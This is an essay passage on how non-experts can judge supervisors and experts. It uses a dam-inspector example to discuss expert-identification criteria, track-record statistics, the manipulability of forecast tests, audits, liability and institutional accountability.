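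Levy compares the novice with an epistemic trespasser, an expert who passes judgement on a question in someone else's field. Experts on the evolution of viruses are often unreliable about whether a lockdown does more good than harm. If training in a neighbouring field is not enough, a novice is unlikely to do better at judging between specialists.

He concludes that the criteria can help people extend trust they already have but cannot justify that trust. Someone who trusts the major universities and scientific academies will trust the experts they endorse. Someone who trusts rival institutions will reason the same way, perhaps just as carefully, and reach the opposite conclusion. Anderson's search, for example, worked because she already trusted Wikipedia's account of the literature and *Scientific American*'s account of the petition. A reader who thought both sources were corrupt could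 have followed every link without changing his mind.

Levy grants that the criteria filter out some unreliable experts and that reminding people to check for conflicts of interest can help. But he thinks it is better to change the environment in which people judge, so that reliable sources are more prominent and widely trusted bodies endorse sound claims.

### How far the objection reaches

Levy's argument against relying on outward signs is strongest for long-running public disputes, where someone has a motive to fake the signs. He observes that when a track record is plain, the dispute usually does not last. The same may be true of other signs. If so, the disputes that last are a biased sample, and outward signs may work better in ordinary life than Levy's examples suggest. A resident who knows no engineering can still see a problem if the dam inspector's licence has lapsed or his brother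 owns the dam. These checks remove some bad inspectors, but they do not catch one who is honest and licensed but has poor judgement.

Independence is also easier to disprove than to establish. If three reports contain the same misspelling and the same arithmetic error, a novice can reasonably suspect that two of the authors copied. To be confident that three inspectors are independent enough, she would need to know whether they learned the same mistaken method, which is the sort of question Levy says she cannot answer. It is therefore safer for novices to use Goldman's condition to lower their trust than to raise it.

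The most important reply is Goldman's argument that novices can verify a few experts by their results and then extend trust to the people those experts train or recommend. Levy is right that a licence only transfers trust from the body that issued it, but on Goldman's account that trust would have started with something novices could observe. Levy answers that results are often disputed too. Economists and epidemiologists still disagree about what the COVID lockdowns achieved, so a novice can hardly use the lockdowns' results to judge either group. Goldman's reply therefore works only in fields where results are visible and people agree on how to read them.

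### Suspending judgement, and trusting that someone would have objected

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly gone further in Levy's direction. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public is not equipped to resolve disagreements between experts and should suspend judgement until expert opinion settles. He is replying to Alberto Giubilini and colleagues, who argued that being trusted is part of what gives someone expert authority, and that counting how many experts hold a view is unreliable because bad incentives can produce a majority.

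Watson distinguishes real disagreements from cases where experts are answering different questions. During the COVID pandemic, a British advisory committee declined to recommend a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds because of uncertainty about its safety, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended it. Watson thinks the public should have suspended judgement on that question. The British government then authorised the vaccine, but it had also considered how isolation affected schooling and mental health. A careful reader could notice this difference without knowing any immunology, so novices can at least sometimes tell what a dispute is about.

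Suspending judgement is less useful advice for people who have to act. Residents below the dam can avoid forming an opinion about the seepage, but they still have to decide whether to stay in their homes. If they stay, they are relying on the inspector whether they believe him or not.

Hrishikesh Joshi argued in 2025 that laypeople are entitled to trust experts only if they see the experts answer objections, including bad ones. Levy (2026) replies in *Social Epistemic Warrant?* that this would not help, because people who cannot tell a good objection from a bad one also cannot tell a good answer from an evasion.

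Levy instead adapts an idea from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. A layperson may dismiss an objection she cannot assess if she can justifiably believe that a good objection would have been addressed by now. Experts must therefore be reliable at noticing serious objections and at changing their minds when they should, and news of any important change must reach her without her having to follow the debate. Levy limits the idea to the broad outlines of matters that attract public attention. Newspapers would report it if climatologists stopped believing in human-caused warming, but they might not report a tiny revision to an estimate of how much warming to expect.

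This may justify a good deal of trust in established science. However, it depends on the experts being reliable, and Levy admits that someone who trusts a bad field may have no way of noticing that it is bad. It also gives the dam town little help. Few people examine the inspector's work, and the engineers who do may keep quiet because he controls their licences, so the residents cannot infer from the silence that nobody has found a mistake.

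### What would settle the dispute

Anderson and Levy disagree about whether novices who apply the criteria choose better experts than novices who do not, which experiments could test. Kahan's participants judged experts as they normally would, so their answers do not show how people would judge experts after learning the criteria and practising them.

Researchers could teach the criteria to a randomly chosen half of a group of novices, then ask everyone to choose between experts in disputes that later evidence has settled. The disputes should be ones the participants have never heard of. Some of the unreliable experts should have impressive credentials and fluent answers, so that the study doesn't test the criteria only on crude impostors. The researchers should also record which institutions each participant trusted at the start. If Anderson is right, training should help even people who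 began by trusting poor sources. On Levy's view, it should help mainly those who already trusted good ones, and might make the others more confident in their mistakes.

A version for supervisors could use inspectors' reports on dams that other engineers later dismantled or thoroughly re-examined. Novices would see the inspectors' qualifications, employers and replies to critics, but not the later findings. If novices who used the criteria picked the more accurate inspectors more often than novices who didn't, residents in the same position would have good reason to use the criteria too.

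## The case for judging by results over time

A supervisor's track record may be better evidence of his competence than any other outward sign, because novices can often find out for themselves whether his past verdicts turned out to be true. Goldman's example is an eclipse, which few people can predict but anyone on the spot can see.

The dam inspector could make predictions of this kind. Suppose he says in October that seepage at the foot of the dam will stay below ten litres a minute when the reservoir fills in March. In March, any resident with a bucket and a watch can check whether he was right. If nineteen of his twenty predictions come true and only eleven of a rival's twenty do, the residents have good reason to prefer him, even though they know no engineering.

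Like the owner of the repaired car, the resident with the bucket can judge the expert's last answer while still needing him for the next one. Results are also harder to fake than the signs that worried Levy, since even a fluent spokesman who explains away a failed prediction cannot make it come true. People can also count how many of a supervisor's verdicts were right without understanding how he reached them.

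The difficulties are in collecting enough results and in ruling out other explanations for a good record.

### Where skill can develop

A good record means little in a field where nobody can become good at the work. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can develop reliable intuitions only if the environment is regular enough for present cues to predict later events and they have long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighting often meets these conditions, but picking individual stocks and making long-range political forecasts do not. They also warned that people can feel just as confident in their intuitions where they have had no chance to learn.

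People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

A supervisor may meet the conditions for only part of his job. Kahneman and Klein mention auditors who are skilled with hard data, such as unpaid invoices, but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud. The dam inspector finds out within months whether he predicted seepage correctly, but he may never find out whether he was right about a dam surviving a great flood. A good record of predicting seepage is therefore weak evidence of how well he judges flood safety.

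The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested people in one of the doubtful fields. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he spent about two decades collecting tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average they did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming recent trends would continue. Specialists did no better than well-read people from other fields, and the experts the media favoured tended to be less accurate.

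Tetlock later helped run a forecasting tournament, funded by a US intelligence agency, in which most questions had answers within a year or so. He called the most accurate 2% of forecasters superforecasters. About 70% of them were in the top 2% again the following year, when luck alone would have kept only about 2% there. So some people can forecast politics well, at least over short periods, and their scores identified them when their credentials and fame would not have.

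### How many results are enough

Suppose the residents would accept an inspector who is right 90% of the time, but not one who is right only 80% of the time. They decide to trust him if he gets enough of his next n verdicts right. They want at most a 5% chance of trusting an 80% inspector, and an 80% chance of trusting a 90% one. The standard approximation is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 83

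The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The inspector would have to get about 73 of the 83 verdicts right. Even if someone could check every report, collecting 83 verdicts would take 83 years at one report a year, or just over four years at twenty dams a year. Smaller differences take many more verdicts to detect, about 280 to tell a 90% inspector from an 85% one. Comparing a 90% inspector with an 80% one takes about 157 verdicts from each when the residents know neither figure in advance.

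Where failures are rare but disastrous, the residents may have only a run of years without one to judge by. If every year carries the same independent chance p of failure, the chance of no failure in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. After n years without a failure, they can therefore be 95% confident that the yearly failure rate is below about 3/n. If a dam has stood for sixty years, they can conclude only that its yearly chance of bursting is below about 5%. Getting that figure below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 years without a failure, or one such year at each of 30,000 similar dams.

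In most years, there is also no flood large enough to test the dam. The chance that no once-in-a-century flood occurs during an inspector's thirty-year career is 74%. Suppose one dam in twenty is unsound, unsound dams burst only in such a flood, and floods strike different dams independently. An inspector who passed thirty dams without looking at them would have an 87% chance of seeing none of them burst in the next ten years. For an inspector who passed only sound dams, the chance would be 100%. Ten years without a burst are only about 1.15 times as likely with the perfect inspector as with the one who never looked (1 ÷ 0.87), so they should barely change anyone's opinion of an inspector.

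Luck becomes a bigger problem when people pick a supervisor from many candidates after seeing their results. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, about one of them will get all ten right (1,000 ÷ 1,024). Suppose the state scores 1,000 would-be inspectors on ten pass-or-fail verdicts and sends the town someone with a perfect score. If one of the 1,000 is right 90% of the time and the rest are guessing, the town has only about a 26% chance of getting the skilled one. With ten that good, the chance of getting a skilled one rises to about 78%. The state could reduce the problem by testing the winner on ten more verdicts, since a guesser has only one chance in 1,024 of another perfect score, while an inspector who is right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance.

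### Verdicts whose results never appear

These calculations assume that people eventually learn the results of a supervisor's verdicts, or of a fair sample of them. But, as with the reservoir kept half empty, people may never learn whether a refusal was right. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have.

Suppose two inspectors examine the same 100 dams, ten of which are unsound. One rejects only those ten, while the other also rejects thirty sound ones. Every dam they approve holds, so both have perfect visible records, even though the second has needlessly left thirty valleys without water. Because rejected dams are never used, the second inspector doesn't find out that most of his rejections were mistaken either, so he can't learn from them.

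Differences in difficulty can make the better supervisor look worse. Huang, in *Track Records*, notes that a top scientist who takes on only extremely difficult questions may have a worse record than less able colleagues. The same could happen if the state sent its best inspector to the most troublesome dams:

| | Routine dams | Difficult dams | All dams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inspector | 81 of 90 right (90%) | 5 of 10 right (50%) | 86 of 100 right |
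| Best inspector | 19 of 20 right (95%) | 56 of 80 right (70%) | 75 of 100 right |

The best inspector is more accurate on both kinds of dam but has the lower total. It would be fairer to compare inspectors on the same dams, or on dams of similar difficulty, but novices may need an engineer to tell them which dams are difficult.

Successful prevention is another result that people rarely see. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, compared county-level results of US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage.

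The data come from ordinary elections rather than an experiment, so they cannot show exactly why voters responded as they did. Voters may not have known about the preparedness spending, or they may have known and not cared. In either case, politicians gain more votes by paying for the damage than by preventing it. By the same logic, an inspector who handles an evacuation well may earn more gratitude than one who found the crack two years earlier and had it repaired.

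Random audits can supply some of the missing results. The state could pick some of the inspector's verdicts at random, including refusals, and send a team to drill into those dams and redo the calculations. A random selection will tend to be typical of his work, and if he does not know in advance which cases the team will check, he cannot save his best work for them.

Audits also produce evidence much faster than floods do. By the 3/n rule, sixty randomly chosen approvals without an error would put his error rate on approvals below about 5%. If he is wrong in 10% of cases, twenty audits have an 88% chance of catching at least one mistake. Auditing refusals would expose the over-cautious inspector above, since thirty of his forty refusals were unnecessary.

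The audit team has to be more accurate than the inspector, and the residents can't judge the team's competence directly either. But the team has an easier task, because it can spend months on a single dam and drill where he could only look. Some supervisors can also test whether their refusals were right. A bank could lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally turn away, but filling a condemned reservoir as a test would be too dangerous. Audits may also change how supervisors behave, for better or worse depending on the institution that runs them.

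### Passing a test without knowing anything

Even a complete record can mislead if a supervisor chooses his verdicts to pass the test. Economists and statisticians have studied this problem mainly for forecasters who state probabilities, such as a weather forecaster who gives a daily chance of rain. An obvious test is calibration, which means that it should rain on about 70% of the days when he says 70%.

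However, calibration does not measure how much a forecaster knows. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains on the first, third and fifth of six days. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, while another gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, although the second forecaster gives no information about which days will be rainy.

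In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster can guarantee good long-run calibration without knowing anything about the weather.

A simpler test shows how this is possible. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, imagine a tester who compares only the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster starts by saying 50%. After that, he says 100% whenever his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. These two totals never differ by more than half a day, so after 100 days his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency of rain, whatever the weather.

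The calibration test is harder to pass because it checks each forecast value separately. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that a forecaster can still pass it. The proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, including how he used any dice to choose. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain each day and announce it to the nearest 10%. Whenever he said 70%, the true chance would be between 65% and 75%, so over many such days the frequency of rain would be close to 70%. The forecaster would therefore have a good reply to any strategy the rainmaker might use.

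The next step uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which applies to finite games in which players may choose at random. If a player has a good reply to every strategy of his opponent, the theorem guarantees that he has a single strategy good against all of them. The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing what the rainmaker is doing.

This inference is valid here only because the game is finite and the forecaster can randomise. If he couldn't randomise, a hostile rainmaker could predict every forecast and make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%. The inference looks like a fallacy, and Hart compares it to concluding that one woman is the mother of all children because every child has a mother. According to Hart, several journals turned down Foster and Vohra's paper because the result "cannot be true".

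Hart also shows that the forecaster can guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/N after N³ forecasts. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% takes 1,000 forecasts, or less than three years of daily forecasting.

Many tests other than calibration would also fail to catch him. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that this is true of a large class of tests with a fixed time limit. In 2008, Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests that can reject a forecaster at any time. Eran Shmaya extended it in *Many inspections are manipulable* (2008) to tests that use an infinitely long record, apart from some mathematically exotic ones.

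These results apply to tests that meet two conditions. Someone who knows the true probabilities must be very likely to pass, whatever those probabilities are. The test must also use only the forecasts the forecaster actually made and the events that followed. If a test meets both conditions, someone who knows nothing can pass it with almost the same probability, however events turn out.

The reasoning is much the same as before. The ignorant forecaster can pass because the test must pass anyone who announces the true probabilities, a condition that protects true experts. If he knew how nature generated the weather, he could announce those probabilities himself. So he has a good reply to each way nature might generate it, and a minimax argument turns these replies into one random strategy that works against all of them.

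Pomatto (2019), in *Testable Forecasts*, gives a simple example. A tester has a benchmark forecast and passes anyone who gave the actual sequence of events a higher probability than the benchmark did. Ten days of rain or no rain can unfold in 1,024 ways. The ignorant forecaster copies the benchmark but picks one sequence at random, lowers its probability to zero, and spreads that probability among the others. He then passes unless the sequence he picked is the one that happens, and the chance of that is one in 1,024.

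The tester could demand a complete theory at the start, including predictions about what would follow events that may never happen. There are tests of this kind that someone who knows nothing cannot pass forever. But *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) proves that he can, with high probability, avoid rejection until any date he chooses in advance. An ignorant inspector who expects to retire in thirty years could therefore choose a date after his retirement and would probably not be rejected during his career.

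### What the theorems leave open

The theorems assume that the forecaster knows how the tester will judge him, chooses his forecasts in order to pass, and can randomise. They also assume that the tester rules out nothing about how events arise and insists on a test that true experts will almost certainly pass. An honest but incompetent inspector does not choose his forecasts to pass the test. If he says 90% when he feels sure but is right only 60% of the time, an ordinary calibration test will expose him once he has made enough predictions. Choosing forecasts strategically also cannot make a dam hold, so the theorems offer no way to fake a record of visible successes and failures.

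They also don't show that ignorant forecasts are as accurate as informed ones. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. In the six-day example, the forecaster who foresaw the rain scores 0, while the one who always said 50% scores 0.25. The score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, which depends on how well the forecaster separates days with different outcomes. Foster and Hart argue in *Calibeating* that testers should use the whole Brier score, because anyone can make the calibration part very small, while refinement reflects expertise.

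The Brier score does not refute the theorems, because a good score also depends on how predictable the events are. If rain were as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, even a forecaster who knew this could not expect to score better than 0.25. A pass mark of 0.2 would fail him, but the theorems apply only to tests that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass.

Calibration is still useful. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) relates it to the regret of people who act on forecasts. Suppose a woman decides whether to carry an umbrella by doing what would be best if the stated probability of rain were correct. If the forecasts are calibrated, then over all the days with the same forecast, no other single choice would have served her better on average. But if the forecast is always 50%, she will either carry an umbrella every day or never carry one.

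### Catching a forecaster who games the test

The proofs also suggest alternatives for the tester, such as testing several forecasters together. The test in Feinberg and Stewart (2008), *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, checks calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. They consider periods in which one forecaster puts the chance of rising unemployment at 40% and another puts it at 30%. Unemployment cannot rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so if this disagreement recurs indefinitely, at least one forecaster must fail the test.

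A true expert is certain to pass this test in the long run. If one takes part, an ignorant forecaster fails for all but a small set of the processes that might generate the data. "Small" is a topological term here, and such a set could still contain the processes people think most likely. If there is no true expert, a stricter version of the test almost always prevents two ignorant forecasters from both passing, but it also fails some true experts.

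The method depends on inspectors disagreeing. If two inspectors secretly used the same random numbers and always announced the same forecast, the town would have nothing to compare, and they could pass as easily as one inspector could. A town with only one inspector cannot use the method.

Alternatively, the tester can make her own forecasts. In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009), she starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the different ways the data might arise, and updates it as results come in. The expert passes if his forecasts eventually give the actual events a higher probability than hers did and keep differing enough from hers. The second condition is needed because an ignorant forecaster could otherwise gamble until he got ahead and then copy her forever. Under both conditions, he has no chance of passing, judged by her prior.

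The test sometimes fails true experts, but only when the tester's own forecasts approach the truth so quickly that she hardly needs an expert. Some priors also make good testing impossible. If she thinks there are only two possible processes, each equally likely, then under any test that reliably passes true experts, someone who just picks one of the two will also pass about half the time. Pomatto works out more generally how much a tester must know in advance for a test to work, and finds that the best tests compare the forecaster with an imaginary rival who begins with a suitably uninformative prior.

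The residents could use this idea without writing down a prior. They could ask a statistician for a simple formula that predicts seepage from rainfall and the water level, then see whether the inspector's predictions are more accurate over several years. Tetlock tested experts against simple rules in much the same way.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, instead define an expert as someone who may not know the right probabilities at first but can pay to find out more, which a charlatan cannot do. They cite evidence from forecasting tournaments, where people who revised their forecasts more often also looked up more information and became more accurate over time. In their scheme, a client offers a fixed fee. Anyone who accepts must name the outcome he thinks least likely and pay a penalty if it happens.

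One of their examples has two possible outcomes and two rival models. Each model gives a 75% chance to a different outcome, and a pilot study identifies the right model 75% of the time. Someone who finds both models equally plausible has a 50% chance of paying the penalty if he answers at once. If he runs the study first and names the outcome that the study makes less likely, the chance falls to 37.5%.

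Suppose the study costs $1,000, the penalty is $16,000 and the fee is $7,500. The expert expects to gain $500 (7,500 − 6,000 − 1,000), so he accepts. A charlatan with the same initial opinion cannot run the study and expects to lose $500 (7,500 − 8,000), so he declines.

But a charlatan who is certain that one model is right thinks he has only a 25% chance of paying, so he expects to gain $3,500 and accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every charlatan, whatever he believes. Their scheme can therefore discourage people who know that they are ignorant, but not an honest inspector who wrongly believes that he understands the dam. It also requires someone who can pay the penalty, and no inspector could pay for the damage if a town flooded.

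### When supervisors follow the best record

Track records can also become less useful even when nobody is trying to cheat. Huang built a computer model of scientists who are trying to find out how often a coin lands heads. They choose between six possible answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin and updates her beliefs, with some making larger errors than others. Everyone can see how well everyone else has predicted the tosses so far, so no results are missing or disputed.

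Huang compared two versions of the model, averaging results over 600 runs of 100 steps each. When scientists rated each other but learned only from their own tosses, the most trusted ones soon tended to be the most accurate. When they also adopted some of the opinions of colleagues with the best records, average accuracy fell, and trust became a much poorer guide to who was accurate.

Early luck explains the difference. After a few tosses, some scientists have good records by chance, and their mistakes spread to the colleagues who listen to them. Opinions then become so similar that further results are little help in telling people apart. If the true chance of heads is 70%, someone who believes 70% will have an average squared error of about 0.21, and someone who believes 72% will have one of 0.2104. Detecting that gap would take a very large number of tosses.

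Waiting helped most, as scientists who ignored each other's opinions for the first fifty tosses became much more accurate once they began to listen. Having half of them choose their advisers at random helped less. Other models give more hopeful results. In one by Bruner and Holman, scientists slowly learn by trial and error whom to consult, and the group ends up relying on its most reliable members. So Huang's result depends partly on how quickly people act on early records, and a simulation cannot show how often real experts act that quickly.

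In Huang's model, rating people did no harm until they started copying whoever had the best rating. Residents who count their inspector's successes do not create this problem, but inspectors who defer to a celebrated colleague might. Inspectors could avoid it by filing their verdicts before seeing their colleague's, although someone would have to make and enforce that rule and keep the records for decades.

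## The case for trusting institutions rather than individuals

An agency can make dam inspectors file their verdicts separately, keep the records for decades and order random audits, none of which a household below the dam can do. Defenders of institutions conclude that residents can rely on whoever holds the inspector's post, even if they can't recognise a competent inspector themselves, provided that the system penalises incompetent inspectors or soon removes them.

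Licensing keeps out candidates who fail an examination, and audits catch some who passed but shouldn't have. An appeal can overturn a bad verdict before it does harm. Liability makes an inspector or his employer pay for damage, and a rival can take over his work if he does it badly. Markets provide some of these protections without officials. The Cato Institute's *How markets produce trust* lists deposits, warranties, lawsuits and the reputation a business earns by staying open for a long time.

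Suppose the state re-examines ten of each inspector's verdicts a year, chosen at random, and dismisses anyone who got three or more wrong. An inspector who is wrong 30% of the time has a 62% chance of losing his job in the first year and a 94% chance of losing it within three. One who is wrong 5% of the time has about a 97% chance of keeping it for all three years. The residents don't have to work out which kind of inspector they have, but they do have to trust the team that re-examines the dams and the officials who dismiss inspectors.

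Appeals protect the town less well, because they depend on somebody wanting to complain. A dam owner ordered to empty his reservoir has a strong reason to appeal. When the inspector wrongly passes the dam, the owner has no wish to appeal, and the residents don't know there is anything to appeal against. An inspector who dislikes seeing his verdicts overturned will therefore lean towards passing dams. Fear of a later disaster pushes him towards failing them, but there is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out.

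Institutions can also enforce procedure more easily than good judgement. Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, studied how people protect themselves when they depend on strangers whom they can neither watch nor assess. In her view, the usual standard of competence requires little more than following the basic procedures of the job, so botched repairs, needless surgery and audits that miss a fraud can all meet it. In one of her examples, a Delaware court held company directors liable after they approved a $688 million takeover in a hasty two-hour meeting. The court would probably have had much weaker grounds if they had misjudged the company's value after a month of research. A licensing board can likewise discipline a dam inspector more easily for never reading the gauges than for reading them all and drawing the wrong conclusion, since only the first breaks the rules.

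### Guardians who need guardians

The residents cannot assess the licensing board, the auditor or the insurer either. Shapiro points out that these guardians know more than the people they protect, work out of their sight and need wide discretion, the same features that made the inspector hard to trust. The town could appoint someone to check the auditor, but then it would have the same worry about that person. Shapiro concludes that guarding the guardians ultimately takes more trust. O'Neill (2002) also thinks the problem has no complete answer. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, she argues that people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete.

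Adding guardians can even reduce checking. Shapiro describes issuers of risky new bonds who bought a guarantee from a respectable insurance company. Overworked credit analysts looked at the insurer instead of studying the project behind the bonds, and gave the bonds a good rating. Investors relied on the rating and lost their money. Other swindlers invented their own insurer, with a logo much like that of the US agency that protects bank deposits.

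The regress can still end if each check is easier to secure than the one before it. *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians* (Lie-Panis, 2026) describes a model in which institutions work this way. Reputation keeps people honest only when the temptation to cheat is fairly weak and others are likely enough to notice. A well-designed institution requires from its members only contributions small enough for reputation to secure, and uses them to restrain someone who faces a bigger temptation.

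Suppose the inspector saves £2,000 by skipping a visit, but would lose £50,000 of work if caught. If the chance of being caught is 1%, his expected loss is £500, so he skips the visit. If the residents set up a rota for spot checks that raises the chance to 10%, his expected loss is £5,000, so he goes. The residents may be tempted to miss their turns too, because each turn takes an hour at the dam, which they value at perhaps £10. But if the neighbours notice half of all absences, and a resident values their good opinion at £50, her expected loss from missing a turn is £25. The residents can therefore keep one another to the rota without appointing a supervisor.

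The rota can show that the inspector came, but not that he was right about the seepage. To establish that, experts have to check one another's work in a way that produces results laypeople can see. The state could choose dams for re-examination by drawing numbered balls in the town hall, with anyone free to watch. Engineers could drill a core from the chosen dam, split it, and send the halves to two laboratories that don't know about each other. Each laboratory would also get a sample whose strength the state already knows. Residents can't test soil, but they can see whether the two reports roughly agree and whether both laboratories got the known sample right.

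This would fail if both laboratories used the same faulty method and the known sample did not expose it. It would also fail if one official could fix the draw, choose the laboratories and read the results before anyone else.

Many real chains of checks fail because the people being checked pay the checkers. Shapiro notes that a single client may provide half or more of an accounting firm's revenue, so an honest but unfavorable report can ruin the firm. Auditors who compete for clients may also soften their standards.

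*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested changes to how factories' pollution auditors were chosen, paid and checked. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

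The researchers changed several rules at once, so it is hard to tell which change mattered most. They also used measurements that a second team could repeat, which is easier than checking whether an inspector has judged a dam well.

### Which protections worked in the laboratory

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) compared several protections in an experiment with 936 students. Participants were divided into groups of four sellers and four customers, who traded for 16 rounds. In each round, a customer was equally likely to have a small problem or a large one, but only the seller found out which. A large repair solved either problem and cost the seller 6 points, while a small repair cost 2 points but solved only a small problem. Customers gained 10 points, minus the price, if the repair worked. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points.

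The researchers tested every combination of four conditions. Under liability, sellers could not supply a repair that was too small. Under verifiability, they could charge only for the repair they had made. In the reputation condition, customers could recognise sellers they had met before, and in the competition condition, they could choose among the four sellers.

| Protection | Customers who traded | Share of possible gains achieved | Large problems that got a small repair |
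|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | 81% | Impossible |

Liability made by far the largest difference. Without any protection, customers earned an average of 1.0 point a round, less than if they had stayed out of the market. With liability, they earned 2.1 points, despite paying higher prices.

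Verifiability, which required sellers to prove which repair they had made, achieved almost nothing by itself, although standard theory predicted that it would work as well as liability. Sellers were expected to choose prices that gave them the same profit on both repairs, so that customers would see they had no reason to cheat and would trade with them. Sellers chose such prices only about 4% of the time. Their most common prices were 6 points for a small repair and 8 for a large one, which gave them a profit of 4 on the small repair and only 2 on the large. They therefore still earned more by making a small repair when the customer needed a large one.

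Reputation attracted customers and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62% of the cases where it could occur. But sellers whom customers could recognise undertreated them about as often as sellers they could not recognise. A customer with a small problem never learns whether the seller would have cheated him over a large one, so dishonest sellers can keep a good reputation for some time. Reputation had a much larger effect in related experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, where buyers always discovered poor quality.

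Competition lowered prices by about two points and brought in more customers, but without liability or verifiability it did not increase total gains. Some protections worked better together. Adding both reputation and competition to verifiability reduced undertreatment from 60% to 36%.

Real liability is weaker than liability in the experiment, which made undertreatment impossible. A court has to establish afterwards what went wrong, and Dulleck and colleagues note that it may be unable to prove, for example, whether a patient is still in pain, and that the outcome may also depend on what the customer did. Sellers in the experiment always knew which repair the customer needed, so the results provide evidence about dishonesty but little about incompetence. When a diagnosis is uncertain, liability for undertreatment gives experts a reason to overtreat.

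Experts in real markets also respond to who pays and how much they stand to profit. Dulleck and colleagues cite research finding that mechanics inspected cars differently depending on whether the cars were under warranty, and that Japanese doctors who sold the drugs they prescribed responded to the profit on each drug. In a later field experiment, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) took computers to repair shops. The average bill was about €70 when they didn't mention insurance, and more than 80% higher when they said insurance would cover it.

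Insurance can also encourage competence. Shapiro reports that some people think it makes professionals careless, while others point out that insurers set standards, inspect their clients' work and charge more to those with bad records. An insurer that would have to pay for a flood has a strong reason to find out which inspectors are good, and can hire engineers to do it. Residents could then compare inspectors by their premiums. This depends on the insurer having enough money to pay for a flood and enough past cases to set the right price, and both are doubtful when disasters are rare.

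### Measuring the wrong thing

An agency that dismisses weak supervisors must measure their work, and supervisors will adapt to whatever measure it chooses. O'Neill argues that such measurement went badly wrong in British public services. Officials chose indicators that were easy to measure and control, then used them to rank and fund schools and hospitals. This gave schools a reason to pick easier exams even if the syllabus was worse, and hospitals a reason to treat whichever patients would shorten the waiting list fastest. Police officers spent so long preparing each case to the required standard that they brought fewer criminals to court.

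The same could happen to the dam inspector. He will hurry if the agency counts inspections, and report trivial faults if it counts the faults he finds.

O'Neill proposes "intelligent accountability", in which professionals would have some freedom to run their own work within a framework of financial and other reporting. They would account for their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to assess them. Under this approach, the inspector would spend a day going through last year's hardest decisions with two dam engineers from another region, instead of sending the agency a table of figures.

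O'Neill's evidence that the existing system failed is weaker than her examples. She argues that if accountability were working, public trust should have revived, and that polls show it has not. But she also argues that such polls are a poor guide to whom people really trust. And she says in her lecture on auditors that an audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy is not worth having. A better test is whether the professionals who do well under a system are the ones who do good work.

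### How the wish to look able changes verdicts

Supervisors also respond to being judged when nobody sets them targets, because their careers depend on what others think of them. The economist Bengt Holmström described this in his career-concerns model. A worker's output depends on his ability, his effort and luck. At first, neither he nor his employers know how able he is. The employers estimate his ability from his output and base his future pay on that estimate.

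Suppose employers expect a new inspector to find 10 faults a year, allowing for the effort they think he will make, and he finds 14. If ability and luck vary equally, they will credit half of the extra four to ability and raise their estimate to 12. He therefore has a reason to work hard even if no contract rewards it. Employers expect this effort and allow for it when they judge his ability, but if he relaxed, they would mistake the fall in output for a lack of ability.

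This incentive to work hard fades as his record grows, even though a longer record makes it easier for employers to choose a good inspector. By his tenth year, they have nine years of results, and four unexpected faults would raise their estimate by only about 0.4 (4 ÷ 11).

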